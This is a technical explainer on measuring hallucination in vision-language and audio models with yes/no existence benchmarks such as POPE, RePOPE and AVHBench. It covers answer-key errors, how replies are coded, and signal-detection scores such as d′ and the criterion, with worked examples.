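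Automatic labeling is cheaper but can change the results considerably. Li and colleagues rebuilt POPE with labels from SEEM, a program that divides an image into objects. On the adversarial set, InstructBLIP's false-alarm rate rose from 45% to 71%, while MiniGPT-4's fell from 50% to 40% and its hit rate fell from 83% to 64%. Li and colleagues attribute the lower scores to SEEM's finer divisions. The new labels also changed the set of questions, so we can't tell from these figures how many of SEEM's labels were wrong.

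### What relabeling POPE found

Neuhaus and Hein measured the errors in POPE's key. Two people rechecked all 500 images and agreed on "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" for each question. The table shows their decisions as percentages.

| Original label | Actually present | Actually absent | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present (same in all sets) | 76.9 | 9.3 | 13.8 |
| Absent, random set | 0.3 | 98.4 | 1.3 |
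| Absent, popular set | 2.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 |
| Absent, adversarial set | 2.2 | 90.5 | 7.3 |
| Absent, all sets | 1.7 | 94.0 | 4.3 |

Most of the wrong "present" labels came from lookalikes or related objects, such as a scooter labeled as a motorcycle, parsley as broccoli, or a mouse and keyboard as a laptop. The wrong "absent" labels were mostly for objects that are hard to see, such as people behind glass or chairs behind a tennis player. The ambiguous cases depended on definitions, such as whether an airport vehicle counts as a car.

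Errors are more common among the present probes partly because most categories are absent from any one image. Suppose 1,000 images each contain four of 80 categories, and the annotators miss 5% of the categories that are present and wrongly mark 0.5% of those that are absent.

| | Truly present | Truly absent | Share of labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 3,800 | 380 | 9.1% |
| Not marked | 200 | 75,620 | 0.3% |

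These annotators are ten times as likely to miss a category as to invent one, yet their "present" labels are wrong over 30 times as often as their "absent" ones. The rates in this example are hypothetical, but the results are close to those for POPE's random set. The popular and adversarial rules pick categories that are more likely to be in the image, so they pick more categories that the annotators missed.

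The corrected key, RePOPE, changed the error counts as follows. Each cell shows the count under the original key and then under the corrected one.

| Model | Misses, random set | False alarms, random | False alarms, popular | False alarms, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 98 → 9 | 60 → 111 | 229 → 216 | 361 → 317 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 132 → 37 | 88 → 146 | 176 → 187 | 328 → 305 |
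| Ovis2-8B | 210 → 50 | 22 → 45 | 74 → 73 | 132 → 114 |
| PaliGemma-3B | 340 → 141 | 11 → 34 | 49 → 54 | 78 → 71 |

False alarms nearly doubled for most models on the random set, stayed about the same on the popular set and fell slightly on the adversarial set. Two changes had opposite effects. Every set gained the same 139 absent probes about lookalikes, which were labelled present in the old key. The random set also lost 24 absent probes that turned out to be wrong or ambiguous, while the popular set lost 105 and the adversarial set lost 142.

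On the random set, at most 24 of InternVL2.5-26B's 60 original false alarms can have dropped out of the count, so lookalikes must account for between 51 and 75 of the new total of 111. That is a false-alarm rate of 37% to 54% on lookalikes, compared with 4% on the original random absent probes. The other 64 to 88 lookalikes had been counted as misses, so at least 64 of the model's 98 recorded misses were correct answers.

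After the correction, 139 of the random set's absent probes are about lookalikes, so the set is no longer a random sample of absent objects. Reporting lookalikes as a separate kind of absent probe would be more informative.

RePOPE is also no longer balanced. On the random set, removing the ambiguous questions left 1,293 present and 1,481 absent probes, and correcting the wrong labels changed those counts to 1,159 and 1,615. Across all three sets, Neuhaus and Hein count 3,539 questions with the answer yes and 4,646 with the answer no. On the random set, a model that always answers no now has an accuracy of 58%, and one that always answers yes has an F1 of 58.9%, compared with 66.7% on a balanced set.

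The shift in balance affects F1 rankings as well. On the random set, Ovis2-4B moved from eighth to first and InternVL2.5-26B-MPO from third to fifteenth, but some of this movement could come from the new ratio of present to absent probes. Hit rates, false-alarm rates and d′ don't depend on that ratio, so they allow a cleaner comparison of the two keys. An evaluator building a new set can restore the balance by replacing each dropped question with a clear one of the same kind.

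### How wrong labels mix the two rates

Let e be the share of present probes whose object is actually absent. On the correctly labeled probes, the model says yes at its true hit rate, H. On the mislabeled ones, it should say yes at its true false-alarm rate, F, because the object isn't there. So

observed H = (1 − e)H + eF

Let g be the share of absent probes whose object is actually present. By the same reasoning,

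observed F = (1 − g)F + gH

Take a model with H = 95% and F = 10%, and a key with e = 10% and g = 2%.

1. Observed H is 0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 10% = 86.5%.
2. Observed F is 0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 95% = 11.7%.
3. d′ falls from 2.93 to 2.29, so the model seems to perceive less than it does.
4. The criterion moves from −0.18 to +0.04. A model that reports objects a little too readily now looks neutral.

Even a model with perfect perception would score only H = 90% and F = 2% with this key.

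Subtracting the second formula from the first shows that wrong labels shrink the gap between the two rates by a fixed factor:

observed H − observed F = (1 − e − g)(H − F)

If the evaluator knows e and g from relabeling a sample, the true hit rate follows from the observed rates:

H = [(1 − g) × observed H − e × observed F] / (1 − e − g)

This correction assumes that a model responds to a mislabeled present probe as it would to any other absent probe. Lookalikes break this assumption because a model is much more likely to mistake a scooter for a motorcycle than to report a giraffe in a kitchen. Suppose the model above says yes to half of the lookalikes instead of 10%. Its observed hit rate is then 90.5%, and the correction gives a true hit rate of 99.5% instead of the actual 95%. The formula for F has the same problem, since objects that annotators missed are probably harder for models to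 see too. The formulas help estimate how much a given error rate could distort the results, but only correcting the labels reliably removes the distortion.

### Heard, seen or both

In a video with sound, "Is there a dog?" could refer to a dog in view or to one barking off camera. *AVHBench* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2024) splits this into two questions, about whether the dog is visible in the video and whether it is making sound in the audio. The benchmark has 1,136 questions of the first kind and 2,290 of the second, and the correct answer is yes for half of each. The absent probes are about things the model can hear but not see, or see but not hear.

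| The dog is | Is it visible? | Is it making sound? |
|---|---|---|
| Seen and heard | yes (used) | yes (used) |
| Heard only | no (used) | yes (not used) |
| Seen only | yes (not used) | no (used) |
| Neither | no (not used) | no (not used) |

The dog is audible in every question about visibility, so the sound can't give away the answer. But adding questions where the dog is silent would help explain false alarms. A model that confuses hearing with seeing would say no whether or not the silent dog was visible, whereas an acquiescent model would say yes in both cases.

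Kim and colleagues also asked the questions with only the relevant input. These are the results for the questions about sound, in percent, with false-alarm rates calculated from the published recall and yes-rates.

| Model | Input | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaMA2 | sound and video | 86.6 | 38.2 |
| Video-LLaMA2 | sound only | 76.4 | 17.0 |
| Gemini-Flash | sound and video | 94.7 | 68.7 |
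| Gemini-Flash | sound only | 94.3 | 63.9 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that video and sound together confuse the models. Video-LLaMA2's results fit that conclusion, since it falsely reported more than twice as many sounds when given video of their supposed sources. But Gemini-Flash made nearly as many false reports without the video, so most of its errors must have another cause.

Models can also fail by not understanding which input a question is about. *Devils in Question Relay* (2026) checks for this by giving Qwen2.5-Omni-7B only the text of each AVHBench question and asking it to name the input needed, with "ambiguous" as an option.

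AVHBench's answer key began with automatic labels. GPT-4 sorted the objects in each video using written captions and the output of an image-tagging program, and assumed that anything heard but not tagged was out of view, which again treats unlabeled as absent. People corrected the sorted lists and then checked the finished questions. One annotator reviewed the answers, another answered from scratch, and a third reviewed a version in which about 10% of the answers were deliberately wrong, which is a good way to test whether a checker is paying attention. The majority decided the final answer. All three agreed on 94.4% of the questions, and they corrected about 20% of the answers.

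For sound and video, the key also has to specify a time window. If a dog barks in the third second of a ten-second clip, the answer to "Is a dog barking?" is yes for the whole clip but no for its last five seconds. The model may also receive less than the whole clip. X-InstructBLIP, for instance, takes only five frames from each video, so a cat that crosses the view in one second may not appear in any of them. The evaluator should count the cat as present when testing the whole system, but should check that it appears in the frames the model receives when testing perception alone.

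If the model gets only the sound from a clip, the answer key should come from people who also only listened. Someone who watches the clip can tell that a hiss comes from a frying pan, but someone who only listens may reasonably hear rain.

Kuan, Huang and Lee (2024), in *Understanding Sounds, Missing the Questions*, applied POPE's three sampling rules to labeled sound clips, with 15,110 present probes and as many absent ones in each set. They scored "no" as the positive class, so their recall is the share of absent sounds that a model correctly rejects. On the random set, SALMONN-7B had a hit rate of about 98% and a false-alarm rate of about 87%, so its recall was 13.4%. A reader used to POPE, which scores "yes" as positive, would misread that recall as meaning the model missed most sounds.

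### Turning replies into answers

The simplest way to get clear replies is to ask for a yes or no. *POPE* in the EvalScope evaluation toolkit adds "Please answer YES or NO without an explanation" to each question. A forced choice makes the model answer even when it is uncertain, and the evaluator needs those answers to measure the criterion. Some replies will still be longer or vaguer, and a program has to turn them into answers.

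LLaVA's developers used a short script to code the replies. A copy published as *eval pope* keeps only the first sentence of the reply and records a no if it contains the word "No", "no" or "not". Otherwise, it records a yes.

| Reply | Script records | Better code |
|---|---|---|
| There isn't a bench. | yes | no |
| NO | yes | no |
| Yes, but it is not empty. | no | yes |
| I cannot tell. | yes | can't tell |
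| I am not sure. | no | can't tell |

The script was adequate for models that began every reply with "Yes" or "No". For other models, it records any reply it doesn't recognize, even an empty one, as a "yes", which can make a model look acquiescent. Li and colleagues acknowledge that word matching can go wrong when a reply contains neither "yes" nor "no".

A language model can also code the replies. VLMEvalKit's *Quickstart* says the toolkit uses a judge model if the user has set up access to one, and otherwise searches for the exact words. Two people could therefore run the same benchmark with the same toolkit and code the replies differently. The method can also vary within a study, as in *ESC* (2026), which codes POPE replies with fixed rules but has GPT-4o judge HallusionBench replies. Evaluators should compare a judge's decisions with hand-coded replies, separately for present and absent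 probes. They should also hide the answer key from the judge, which might otherwise interpret a vague reply as the right answer.

Hedged replies also need a coding rule. "There appears to be a bench" can count as a yes because it commits to an answer, while "It could be a bench" does not commit to one. A reply like "I'm sorry, I cannot see any dog in the video" is harder to code, because it may mean that the dog is absent or that the model couldn't process the video. Asking again for a one-word answer usually settles which is meant, provided the evaluator applies the same rule to every model.

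Models that reason at length before answering may mention both possible answers, so searching the whole reply is unreliable. Asking for the answer on a separate last line and coding only that line is safer. If a reply reaches its length limit before that line, it has no answer, and the evaluator should record it as cut off. Models may take longer to confirm that something is absent than to find it, which would make cut-offs more common on absent probes.

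### What to do with non-answers

Suppose a model gets 100 present and 100 absent probes and replies that it can't tell on 20 of each. It answers 90% of the remaining 80 of each kind correctly, with no bias toward yes or no. Its measured accuracy and bias then depend on how the evaluator codes the 40 non-answers.

| Non-answers count as | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
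| "no" | 72% | 8% | 1.99 | +0.41 |
| "yes" | 92% | 28% | 1.99 | −0.41 |
| wrong | 72% | 28% | 1.17 | 0 |
| left out | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |

Counting non-answers as "no" makes the model look biased against reporting objects, and counting them as "yes" makes it look biased toward reporting them. Counting them as wrong lowers its measured discrimination by more than half. Leaving them out gives the correct result here, but it overstates the performance of a model that declines the hard questions. Refusals can also cluster on certain entities, such as weapons, and leaving them out would then unbalance the present and absent probes for those entities.

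The best solution is to report the share of non-answers separately for present and absent probes, next to the rates for the questions the model answered. If that share is large, as it was for GPT-4o-mini in the DASH study, the evaluator can also give the range of possible hit rates, from counting every non-answer as a no to counting every one as a yes.

AVHBench shows how much this choice could matter. Kim and colleagues tried a question up to five times if the model gave no clear answer, then counted it as wrong if the answer was still unclear. The retries may have changed little, because the team also set the temperature (the randomness in word choice) to 0 to make the replies repeatable. X-InstructBLIP scored only 18.1% accuracy on the questions about visibility, where guessing would give 50%.

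The published scores imply a hit rate of 15.0% and a false-alarm rate of 78.8%, which give a d′ of −1.84. It is more likely that the model often gave no clear answer, and the scoring recorded each non-answer as the wrong answer, than that the model perceived the objects well and reported the opposite, as the d′ literally implies. However, the number of non-answers isn't published.

An evaluator can also test whether a model declines to answer when it should, using a separate run that offers "can't tell" as a third option. Images that people find ambiguous, such as those Neuhaus and Hein removed, are well suited to this run. A model that uses the option sensibly will choose it more often for those images than for clear ones.

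### Reading probabilities instead of words

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, a piece of text such as a word or part of one. An evaluator with access to these probabilities can compare those of "yes" and "no" directly. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2023) do this for POPE questions in *ChEF* because they consider it more reliable than reading free text. This method produces an answer even when the model would have replied "I can't tell", so the written replies are worth checking as well.

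The evaluator also has to compare the right tokens. For LLaVA-1.5, "yes", "Yes" and "Yes" with a space before it are different tokens. Jayakumar and Thilak examined a rule that compares only the lowercase forms without a space, but the model answered all 9,000 questions with the capitalized forms preceded by a space. The table shows the results of both ways of reading its answers on POPE's adversarial set.

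| Tokens compared | Yes-rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All common forms of "yes" and "no" | 45.2% | 78.3% | 12.1% | 1.95 | +0.19 |
| Lowercase without a space | 76.0% | 95.9% | 56.1% | 1.58 | −0.94 |

The faulty rule coded 924 of the model's 1,644 "No" answers as yes and none of its "Yes" answers as no. This made a model that was slightly reluctant to report objects appear to report them very readily.

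Copying the correct tokens' numbers from one model to another can fail too, because models number their tokens differently. When Jayakumar and Thilak used LLaVA-1.5's numbers for Qwen2-VL, Qwen2-VL scored an F1 of zero. They recommend looking up the tokens in each model's own vocabulary and saving the first token of every reply so that others can check the result.

### Separate conversations and repeatable answers

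Pham and Schott got similar results with shared and separate conversations, but a newer model that has seen the benchmark's format in training could behave differently, so starting a new conversation for each question is still safer. An evaluator who wants to test long conversations should randomize the order of the questions separately for each image.

Most evaluators use greedy decoding, where the model always produces the most probable token. With sampling, it instead picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. Consider a model that gives "yes" a probability of 80% on every present probe and 60% on every absent one. With greedy decoding, it always says yes, so its hit and false-alarm rates are both 100%. With sampling, the rates are 80% and 60%, which shows that the model can tell present from absent probes to some extent.

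Kuan and colleagues tested audio models both ways. On the random set, Qwen-Audio-Chat's hit rate was 99% with greedy decoding and 91% with sampling, while its false-alarm rate was 70% and 67%. On the popular set, SALMONN-7B's hit rate was 98% either way, but its false-alarm rate was 68% with greedy decoding and 85% with sampling. Sampling does not move every model in the same direction, so results from the two methods aren't comparable. (Some decoding methods, such as contrastive decoding, aim to reduce hallucination, and an evaluator should treat those as changes to the model.)

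Greedy decoding is the simpler default because it gives nearly the same answers each time. With sampling, the evaluator should ask each question several times and average the results. Ten replies to one question still cover only one image, so the margin of error should not treat them as ten questions.

Papers often publish scores without these details. Jayakumar and Thilak compared six papers that report an F1 for the unmodified LLaVA-1.5 7B on POPE's adversarial set. The figures range from 73.5 to 82.1, and none of the papers states how the replies were coded. The difference could come from the coding, the prompt wording, the decoding method or compression of the model. If the papers had included the raw replies, prompts and settings, anyone could check.

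## Calculating discrimination and response tendency

Counting the coded replies gives the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F. Both rates depend on how well the model distinguishes present from absent and on how readily it reports that something is there. Signal detection theory, from the psychology of perception, provides a way to calculate these two factors separately.

### Two distributions and a cut-off

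The theory assumes that the model reports an object whenever the evidence for it exceeds a cut-off. The evidence varies from picture to picture, so the present probes form one bell curve on the evidence scale and the absent probes form another, centred at a lower value. The curves overlap because some absent objects look more likely than some present ones.

In the standard version, both curves have a standard deviation of 1 and the zero point lies midway between their centers. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) writes it out for memory tests, in which people say whether they have seen an item before. The same equations for existence questions are

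H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Here d′ is the distance between the centers of the two curves, c is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If d′ = 2 and c = 0.5, then H = Φ(0.5) = 69.1% and F = Φ(−1.5) = 6.7%.

An evaluator knows H and F and has to work backwards. The function z undoes Φ, so that z(84.1%) = 1, z(50%) = 0 and z(2.3%) = −2. Solving the two equations gives the formulas used in the earlier calculations:

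d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

When c is zero, the miss rate equals the false-alarm rate, and accuracy on a balanced set is Φ(d′/2). A d′ of 1 then gives 69% accuracy, a d′ of 2 gives 84%, and a d′ of 3 gives 93%.

### Which scores change when only the cut-off moves

Here is a model with a fixed d′ of 2 on a balanced set, at five different cut-offs.

| | c = −1 | c = −0.5 | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 |
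|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (recall) | 97.7% | 93.3% | 84.1% | 69.1% | 50.0% |
| False-alarm rate | 50.0% | 30.9% | 15.9% | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| Accuracy | 73.9% | 81.2% | 84.1% | 81.2% | 73.9% |
| Precision | 66.2% | 75.2% | 84.1% | 91.2% | 95.6% |
| F1 | 78.9% | 83.3% | 84.1% | 78.7% | 65.7% |
| Yes-rate | 73.9% | 62.1% | 50.0% | 37.9% | 26.1% |
| H − F | 47.7% | 62.5% | 68.3% | 62.5% | 47.7% |
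| d′ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Every score except d′ changes, although the model's evidence stays the same. On a balanced set, H − F = 2 × accuracy − 1, so accuracy and H − F give the same information. Both are highest at c = 0 and fall equally as c moves away from 0 in either direction.

F1 favors models that readily answer "yes" because its formula ignores correct rejections. In the table, it is 78.9% for the model most ready to say "yes" and 65.7% for the most reluctant one. A developer who tunes a model for F1 will therefore lose more points for caution than for false alarms. F1 is still a standard score for POPE; Sun and colleagues, for example, report it together with accuracy.

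Precision and recall mostly reflect a model's cut-off for answering yes. Neuhaus and Hein noticed that the rankings of their 17 models by precision and by recall roughly followed their yes-rates. On average across the three sets, the model with the highest yes-rate (58.3%) had the highest recall and the lowest precision.

The yes-rate depends on discrimination as well as the cut-off. With c at −1, a model that cannot tell present from absent answers yes to 84% of a balanced set, while one with a d′ of 4 answers yes to 58%.

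Two models can also have similar accuracy but make opposite errors. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* compares gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini on a text benchmark about when to call a software tool. Averaged over examples that need the tool and examples that don't, their accuracies are 65% and 64%. But gemma-2-9b rarely calls the tool even when it should, while Phi-3.5-mini calls it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't.

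### Recovering H and F from published scores

Many papers give accuracy and the yes-rate but not the false-alarm rate. On a balanced set, half the probes are present and half absent, so

accuracy = (H + 1 − F)/2

yes-rate = (H + F)/2

Adding the two equations cancels F, and subtracting the first from the second cancels H:

H = accuracy + yes-rate − 0.5

F = yes-rate − accuracy + 0.5

For example, MiniGPT-4 had an accuracy of 77.8% and a yes-rate of 54.8% on POPE's random set in 2023, which gives H = 82.6% and F = 27.0%. The published recall of 82.7% differs from H because of rounding.

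From these rates, MiniGPT-4's d′ is about 1.56. LLaVA said yes to 95% of the same questions and was only 54% accurate, but its d′ is about 1.54. Nearly all of the 23-point gap in accuracy comes from the cut-off, c, which is about −0.16 for MiniGPT-4 and −2.11 for LLaVA.

LLaVA's figure is much less certain, though, because the model missed only three objects in 1,500. One miss would have given a d′ of 1.87, and six would have given 1.32.

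The short formulas fail if the set is unbalanced. If p is the share of present probes, the general versions are

H = (accuracy + yes-rate − 1 + p)/(2p)

F = (yes-rate − accuracy + 1 − p)/(2(1 − p))

On the corrected answer key for POPE, where 43% of the probes ask about objects that are present, the short formula would give InternVL2.5-26B a hit rate of 92.3% instead of 99.0%. Both versions of the formula also assume that every reply counts as a yes or a no.

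### Rates of 0% and 100%

A hit rate of 100% has no finite z, so d′ would be infinite. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds half a "yes" to the count and one probe to the total:

corrected rate = (number of "yes" replies + 0.5)/(number of probes + 1)

On POPE's random set, MultiModal-GPT answered yes to all 1,500 present probes and to 1,499 of the 1,500 absent ones. Its corrected rates are 99.97% and 99.90%, which give a d′ of 0.31, but d′ would be 0 if its single "no" had been a "yes".

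The correction also sets an upper limit on d′, which rises with the number of probes. A model that makes no errors gets a d′ of 3.96 with 20 probes of each kind and 6.81 with 1,500, so values near the limit aren't comparable between sets of different sizes. Within one comparison, the evaluator should correct every model's rates, including rates that don't need it, so that all the scores include the adjustment.

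### Two models that change places twice

Neuhaus and Hein published each model's counts on the original POPE labels and on their corrected ones, averaged over the three sets. These are the counts for two of the models. F1 is as published, and the other scores follow from the counts. (Applying the log-linear correction would change d′ by less than 0.02.)

| | InternVL2.5-26B, old key | PaliGemma2-3B, old key | InternVL2.5-26B, corrected key | PaliGemma2-3B, corrected key |
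|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 1,402 | 1,195 | 1,167.7 | 1,062.3 |
| Misses | 98 | 305 | 12 | 117.3 |
| False alarms | 216.7 | 40 | 214.7 | 44.3 |
| Correct rejections | 1,283.3 | 1,460 | 1,334 | 1,504.3 |
| Hit rate | 93.5% | 79.7% | 99.0% | 90.1% |
| False-alarm rate | 14.4% | 2.7% | 13.9% | 2.9% |
| F1 | 90.1% | 87.4% | 91.3% | 92.9% |
| d′ | 2.57 | 2.76 | 3.41 | 3.19 |
| c | −0.23 | +0.55 | −0.62 | +0.31 |

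For InternVL2.5-26B on the old key, the calculation runs as follows.

1. H = 1,402/1,500 = 93.5%, and z(H) = 1.51.
2. F = 216.7/1,500 = 14.4%, and z(F) = −1.06.
3. d′ = 1.51 + 1.06 = 2.57.
4. c = −½(1.51 − 1.06) = −0.23.

The average counts give an F1 of 89.9%, slightly below the published 90.1%, which is the mean of the F1 scores from the three sets.

Correcting the key moved the lead in F1 from InternVL to PaliGemma2. On the old key, InternVL had 207 more hits but also 177 more false alarms, so it made fewer errors overall. The relabeling removed about half of its lead in hits, because many of PaliGemma2's supposed misses were lookalikes or ambiguous cases. InternVL still had 170 more false alarms than PaliGemma2.

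The corrected key has more absent probes than present ones, which widened PaliGemma2's lead because false alarms lower F1 more when absent probes are more common. With the same hit and false-alarm rates on a balanced set, the F1 scores would be 93.0% and 93.4%, a gap of about 0.4 points instead of the published 1.6.

The ranking by d′ reverses in the opposite direction. Under the corrected key, PaliGemma2's hit rate rose by 10.4 percentage points, from 79.7% to 90.1%, which added 0.45 to its d′. InternVL's hit rate rose by only 5.5 points, from 93.5% to 99.0%, but this added 0.81 to its d′ because z gets steeper as a rate approaches 100%.

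Because of this steepness, a few errors can change d′ substantially near the ceiling. InternVL's lead on the corrected key depends on it missing only 12 of about 1,180 present probes. Ten more misses would lower its hit rate by less than one percentage point, but its d′ would fall to 3.17 and PaliGemma2 would lead again. A few remaining errors in the answer key could have the same effect.

The criterion, c, is more stable across the two keys. Under both, InternVL is biased toward reporting objects and PaliGemma2 is biased against reporting them, with a large difference in c (0.78 on the old key and 0.92 on the corrected one). The evidence that the models differ in perception is much weaker.

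### When the evidence varies unequally

The formulas for d′ and c assume that the evidence varies as much for present probes as for absent ones. This assumption is doubtful for existence questions, since present objects range from a bus that fills the picture to a fork half hidden by a plate.

Suppose the evidence on absent probes has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the evidence on present probes has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A cut-off at 0.5 gives H = 84.1%, F = 30.9% and a d′ of 1.5. A cut-off at 2 gives H = 50.0%, F = 2.3% and a d′ of 2.0. The higher cut-off raises d′, so the model appears to perceive more even though only its response tendency has changed.

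An evaluator can check for this by measuring H and F at many cut-offs. A plot of H against F is called a receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, curve. If the evidence follows two bell curves, plotting z(H) against z(F) instead gives a straight line. Its slope, s, is the standard deviation for absent probes divided by that for present probes, so it is 1 if the variances are equal. A measure that allows for unequal variances is

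d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

In the example, s is 0.67 and d_a is 1.57 at both cut-offs.

Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, measured such slopes for three text models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models answered factual questions at seven temperatures, for 168,000 trials in all. Cacioli treated correct answers as the signal and the probability that a model gave to its own answer as the evidence. The slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions, and mostly between 0.52 and 0.84. (The paper's formula for d_a multiplies z(H) by s instead of z(F), which would be right only if s were the inverse ratio.)

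The evidence was not always bell-shaped either. If it had been, a direct fit of the variance ratio would have matched the slope. On one set of questions, the two matched for Mistral-7B (both 0.57) but not for the base Llama-3-8B (1.17 from the fit and 0.78 from the slope).

These slopes are for factual questions, so they can't be carried over to existence probes, but they do show that equal variance needs checking. The slope can change which of the two POPE models leads in discrimination. On the old key, PaliGemma2 leads if the slope is above about 0.78, and InternVL leads if it is lower. On the corrected key, InternVL leads for any slope below 1.27. Published counts give only one point on each model's curve, so the slope is unknown.

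### ROC curves from answer probabilities

If the evaluator can read the probabilities of "yes" and "no", the log probability of "yes" minus that of "no" gives a graded measure of evidence for each probe. Moving a cut-off along this scale traces the whole ROC curve from a single run.

The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen present probe scores higher than a randomly chosen absent one. It is 50% for a model that cannot tell them apart and 100% for one that always ranks them correctly. It needs no assumption about bell curves. Evaluators who want a figure on the d′ scale can use

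d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

An AUC of 76% corresponds to a d′ of 1, and 92% to a d′ of 2.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used this method to test whether language models could distinguish German texts written by people from those written by AI. In 23 of 36 conditions, a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. Counting the answers would have revealed little in those conditions, but the probabilities still ranked the texts. As with the log-linear correction, the number of items limits the highest possible d′. In Laubrock's tests with true and false statements, this maximum was 3.64 for 100 pairs and 4.54 for 748.

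Laubrock also tested the theory's central prediction, that a change in response bias moves the criterion but does not change discrimination. The prompt gave the share of AI-written texts in the study as either 20% or 80%. Across 72 comparisons, this changed c by an average of 1.19 and d′ by 0.14. Swapping the order of the two answer options changed c by 0.78 and d′ by 0.16.

The prediction held only approximately. In 28 of the 72 comparisons, d′ changed by more than chance would explain, though in no consistent direction. In another 24, the criterion did not move because the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both stated shares. Many of the models also started with a d′ near zero, so there was little discrimination to affect. A difference of 0.1 or 0.2 in d′ between two prompts is therefore weak evidence of a change in perception.

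Other attempts to move only the criterion have been less successful. When Cacioli told models to be conservative, their criteria shifted by at most 0.11, while d_a fell by 0.11 to 0.25. Raising the temperature changed both the criterion and the AUC, partly because it changed which answers the models wrote. If the evaluator instead reads the log-odds of a one-word answer, temperature does not change the ROC curve, because it divides all the log-odds by the same number and so preserves their order.

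### Why criteria from different sets are not comparable

The criterion c is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, and the midpoint depends on the probes. InternVL2.5-26B has the same hits in all three POPE sets, but its c on the old key is +0.12 with random absent objects, −0.24 with popular ones and −0.40 with adversarial ones. The model appears to lean slightly toward "no" on the first set and toward "yes" on the last only because plausible absent objects raised the false-alarm rate, which shifted the midpoint.

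*Sensitivity or Criterion?* also says that a criterion calculated from any benchmark's yes-or-no labels is relative to that benchmark's mix of examples. Evaluators can compare c between models on the same probes, or between wordings of the same probes, but they can't conclude from it that a model is more inclined to say yes on one benchmark than on another.

### A recent use with pairs of animals

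In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) used d′ and c for a related yes-or-no task. They showed 18 models two photographs side by side and asked whether both were of the same individual animal, such as a particular zebra or whale shark. The correct answer was yes for half the pairs. They applied the log-linear correction to every rate and combined the counts from five species before calculating a single d′ for each model.

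Some models ranked differently by accuracy than by d′. With randomly chosen pairs, Qwen2.5-VL-3B had a lower accuracy than InternVL3.5-30B (55.9% versus 61.2%) but a higher d′ (0.66 versus 0.57). Qwen's strong preference for one answer lowered its accuracy. With c at zero, its d′ would correspond to an accuracy of about 63%.

In the hard condition, the researchers chose different animals that looked alike and photographs of the same animal that looked different. The d′ was negative for 17 of the 18 models, meaning they answered "same" more often for different animals than for the same one. A model whose answers didn't depend on the photographs would score about zero. The 17 models were judging by overall appearance, which was misleading in this condition.

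Rayeed and colleagues also found that c became more negative as the pairs got harder, and concluded that models say yes more often on harder tasks. The choice of pairs may explain part of the change in c, because making different animals look more alike moves the midpoint from which c is measured.

### Standard errors

Benchmarks contain a sample of the questions that the evaluator could have asked, so another sample would give somewhat different rates. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing a standard error with every score. For independent questions and one reply each, the standard error of a hit rate is

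SE(H) = √[H(1 − H)/n]

where n is the number of present probes. The false-alarm rate has the same formula with F and the number of absent probes. InternVL's hit rate of 93.5% on the old key has a standard error of 0.64 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 92.2% to 94.7%.

For d′, each rate's uncertainty has to be scaled by the steepness of z at that point. If φ is the height of the bell curve,

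SE(d′) = √[H(1 − H)/(n₁ φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F)/(n₂ φ(z(F))²)]

with n₁ present and n₂ absent probes. The standard error of c is half as large. This is an approximation, and it works poorly when a model makes only a few errors of one kind.

Treating the average counts for the two POPE models as results from one set gives these estimates.

| | Old key | Corrected key |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B, d′ | 2.57 (SE 0.06) | 3.41 (SE 0.12) |
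| PaliGemma2-3B, d′ | 2.76 (SE 0.08) | 3.19 (SE 0.08) |
| InternVL minus PaliGemma2 | −0.19 | +0.22 |
| 95% interval for the difference | −0.39 to +0.01 | −0.06 to +0.50 |

Both intervals include zero, so neither key clearly shows which model discriminates better. The intervals treat the two models' results as unrelated, which probably makes them too wide, and treat the questions as independent, which probably makes them too narrow.

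If a model samples its replies at random, averaging several replies per question reduces the noise this adds, and averaging the probability of "yes" instead removes it. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. In one of Miller's examples, the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Greedy decoding turns each probability into a 0 or a 1, so the score is no more precise than one based on a single sampled reply. Using the probabilities would cut the variance by two thirds.

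### Why 9,000 questions are not 9,000 observations

Researchers often run all three POPE sets and count 9,000 questions per model, as *HalluPrism* (2026) does. The sets share the same 1,500 present probes, so counting them as 4,500 makes the standard error of the hit rate too small by a factor of √3 (about 1.73).

The 4,500 absent probes contain more information than the repeated present probes, although the popular and adversarial sets overlap. The standard error of InternVL's overall accuracy on the old key is 0.32 points if all 9,000 questions are treated as independent and 0.41 points after allowing for the repeated present probes.

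The repetition also provides a check on published results. With greedy decoding, a model should have the same number of hits in every set, but *CAST* (2026) reports 1,360 hits for the unmodified LLaVA-1.5 7B on the popular set and 1,340 on the random one. Random sampling of replies or a change in the prompts or probes could explain the difference.

Questions about the same photograph are also related, because a blurred or crowded picture makes all its objects harder to recognize. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a standard correction called the design effect:

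design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

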